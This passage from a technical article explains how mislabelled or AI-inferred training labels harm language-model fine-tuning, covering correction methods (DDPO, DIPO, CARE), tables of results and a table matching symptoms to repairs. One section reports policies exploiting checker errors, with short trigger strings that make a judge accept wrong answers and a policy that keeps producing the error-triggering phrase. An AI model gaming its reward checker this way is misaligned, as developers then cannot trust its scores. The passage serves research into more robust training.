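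The other method, DIPO, builds on IPO and trains the policy to beat the starting model as often as possible. A judge estimates the policy's win rate on fresh outputs, and DIPO corrects the estimate:

win rate = judge's estimate − average of ½(w₁ − w₂)(AI label − human label)

The average covers the human-labelled pairs, and a label is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. The weight w₁ compares how likely the policy is to write the first response and the starting model to write the second with how likely that pair is in the human-labelled data. The weight w₂ is defined the same way, with the two responses swapped. The weights change with the policy, so the correction stays relevant to its current outputs. But they become unreliable if the policy writes responses unlike any in the human-labelled data.

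In most of their tests of DDPO, Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels at random and restored the correct labels for 20% of the pairs. They also ran tests that used a weaker model's labels instead of random flips and a stronger model's labels instead of human ones. The table shows win rates against reference answers.

| Task and method | Mixed labels, no correction | Corrected | All labels correct |
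|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random flips, DDPO | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips, DDPO | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weaker judge, DDPO | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| Summaries, weaker judge, DIPO | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

DDPO closed about 90% of the gap when the errors were random but only 60% with a real judge. DIPO closed about 20%. Giving the human labels extra weight raised DIPO's result to 82.4%. The experiments did not include a policy trained only on the correct fifth of the labels, so they don't show how much the AI labels added.

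### Where corrections fail

Corrections that assume random errors can fail even when they use the right error rate. One did in Zhu and Kang's tests, where half the answer keys were wrong and the wrong keys were the model's own earlier mistakes. A correction that uses the same rates for every problem cannot separate wrong keys from correct ones, so the policy still learns the wrong answers.

The training reward did not reveal the errors. The model earned 149% more reward when it trained on its own wrong answers than on correct ones, because it already tended to give those answers. It was also less likely after training than before to find a right answer in several attempts.

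The correction did not reliably help with human mistakes either. In the tests with database queries, it left models 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than training on corrected examples did, and one model did worse with it than without it. Replacing the wrong labels worked, and Gupta and Joshi found no other successful remedy for wrong answer keys among the studies they reviewed.

Corrections can help when errors depend only on whether an answer is right, or on its format. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that sends about 10% of the answers a rule-based checker rejects to a small language model, which estimates how many of them are right. When the checker rejected right answers because of their format, the method raised the average score from 20.4 to 31.2. With the natural errors of real checkers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

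When a policy can exploit a checker's errors, the checker itself needs repair. In one study in the review, researchers searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then retrained the judge to reject them. This prevented all eight of the collapses that wrong acceptances had caused, but a new search found other strings that worked up to 31% of the time. Egashira and colleagues instead replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on some steps. They had to do this every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the phrase that triggered the error.

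### Where to spend human labels

Relabelling everything would give up the savings that led developers to infer labels in the first place. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied which labels to buy when a model trains on its own majority votes, which can otherwise lead to collapse. They measured the value of a true label by how much it would change the GRPO update for that problem:

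value = √(sum of (true advantage − current advantage)²)

GRPO computes an answer's advantage by adjusting its reward for the rest of the group. If a model gives eight answers to a problem and five are 12, the majority label is 12.

| True situation | Value of buying the label |
|---|---|
| 12 is right | 0 |
| None of the eight answers is right | 2.8 |
| Two of the other three answers are right | 5.3 |

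Buying the true label helps most when the model usually gives a particular wrong answer but sometimes finds the right one. Training then stops reinforcing the wrong answer and reinforces the right one instead. If none of the eight answers is right, the true label only stops training from reinforcing the wrong answer, because all eight get the same reward of zero.

Calculating this value requires the true label, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict it. Their method, CARE, uses the first classifier to find problems where the majority answer is probably right and keeps those labels. It buys true labels for the remaining problems with the highest predicted value and drops the rest from training. The classifiers use the spread and lengths of the model's answers, along with its internal representations, and learn from each new batch of purchased labels.

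The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model. In the middle four rows, the developer buys labels for 20% of the problems.

| Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Bought at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Bought where answers varied most | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| Bought by true value | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
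| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True labels for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Training still collapsed when the purchased labels went to random problems or to those with the most varied answers, but not with CARE. Targeting explains part of the difference, since CARE got worse when it chose at random among the problems it distrusted. But CARE also beat a selection based on the true values, which kept the majority label for every other problem, while CARE discarded the labels it distrusted. The simpler methods also improved when Wang and colleagues trained only on the purchased labels. A developer with a small budget should therefore consider removing doubtful labels as well as replacing some of them.

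Another model can do some checks before a person does. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that consults a small language model only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer. The second check raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. In another study, researchers generated 16 programs per task to find which sets of software tests wrongly accepted the most programs. Repairing the 18 worst sets removed about half of the wrong acceptances.

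When labels depend on each other, a simple priority score for a judgment is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the number of labels that depend on it. A judgment with a 5% chance of being wrong and 64 dependent labels scores 3.2, while one with a 40% chance and a single dependent label scores 0.4. If the chance of error comes from the model that made the judgment, the score will be too low for mistakes the model made confidently, so the developer should estimate that chance from the audit where possible.

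Part of the human labeling budget should still go to randomly chosen examples. Human labels bought for examples that looked doubtful will exaggerate the overall error rate, and they will also distort DDPO's correction unless the developer adjusts for each pair's chance of selection. The random sample can also uncover errors in examples that neither the model nor the developer flagged as doubtful.

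### Matching symptoms to repairs

| Symptom | Likely cause | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| Many wrong labels involve the same item | One wrong answer misplaced it | Repeat that comparison with another person and recompute the labels that depend on it |
| Errors increase with the number of inference steps | Chains combine mistakes or different people's tastes | Drop the longest chains and apply closure to one person's answers at a time |
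| Many cycles | Random errors or circular preferences | Repeat the comparisons in the cycles before applying closure |
| Few cycles but frequent disagreement with fresh human labels | Systematic error | Find the property behind it and relabel the affected pairs |
| A few annotators often contradict the rest | Carelessness or a different taste | Review their answers, then weight by reliability if they were careless |
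| Training reward rises while accuracy on checked outputs falls | Exploitable error or majority-vote collapse | Stop training, then repair the checker or buy true labels |
| A correction with the right error rate doesn't help | Wrong labels follow the model's own mistakes | Relabel those examples |
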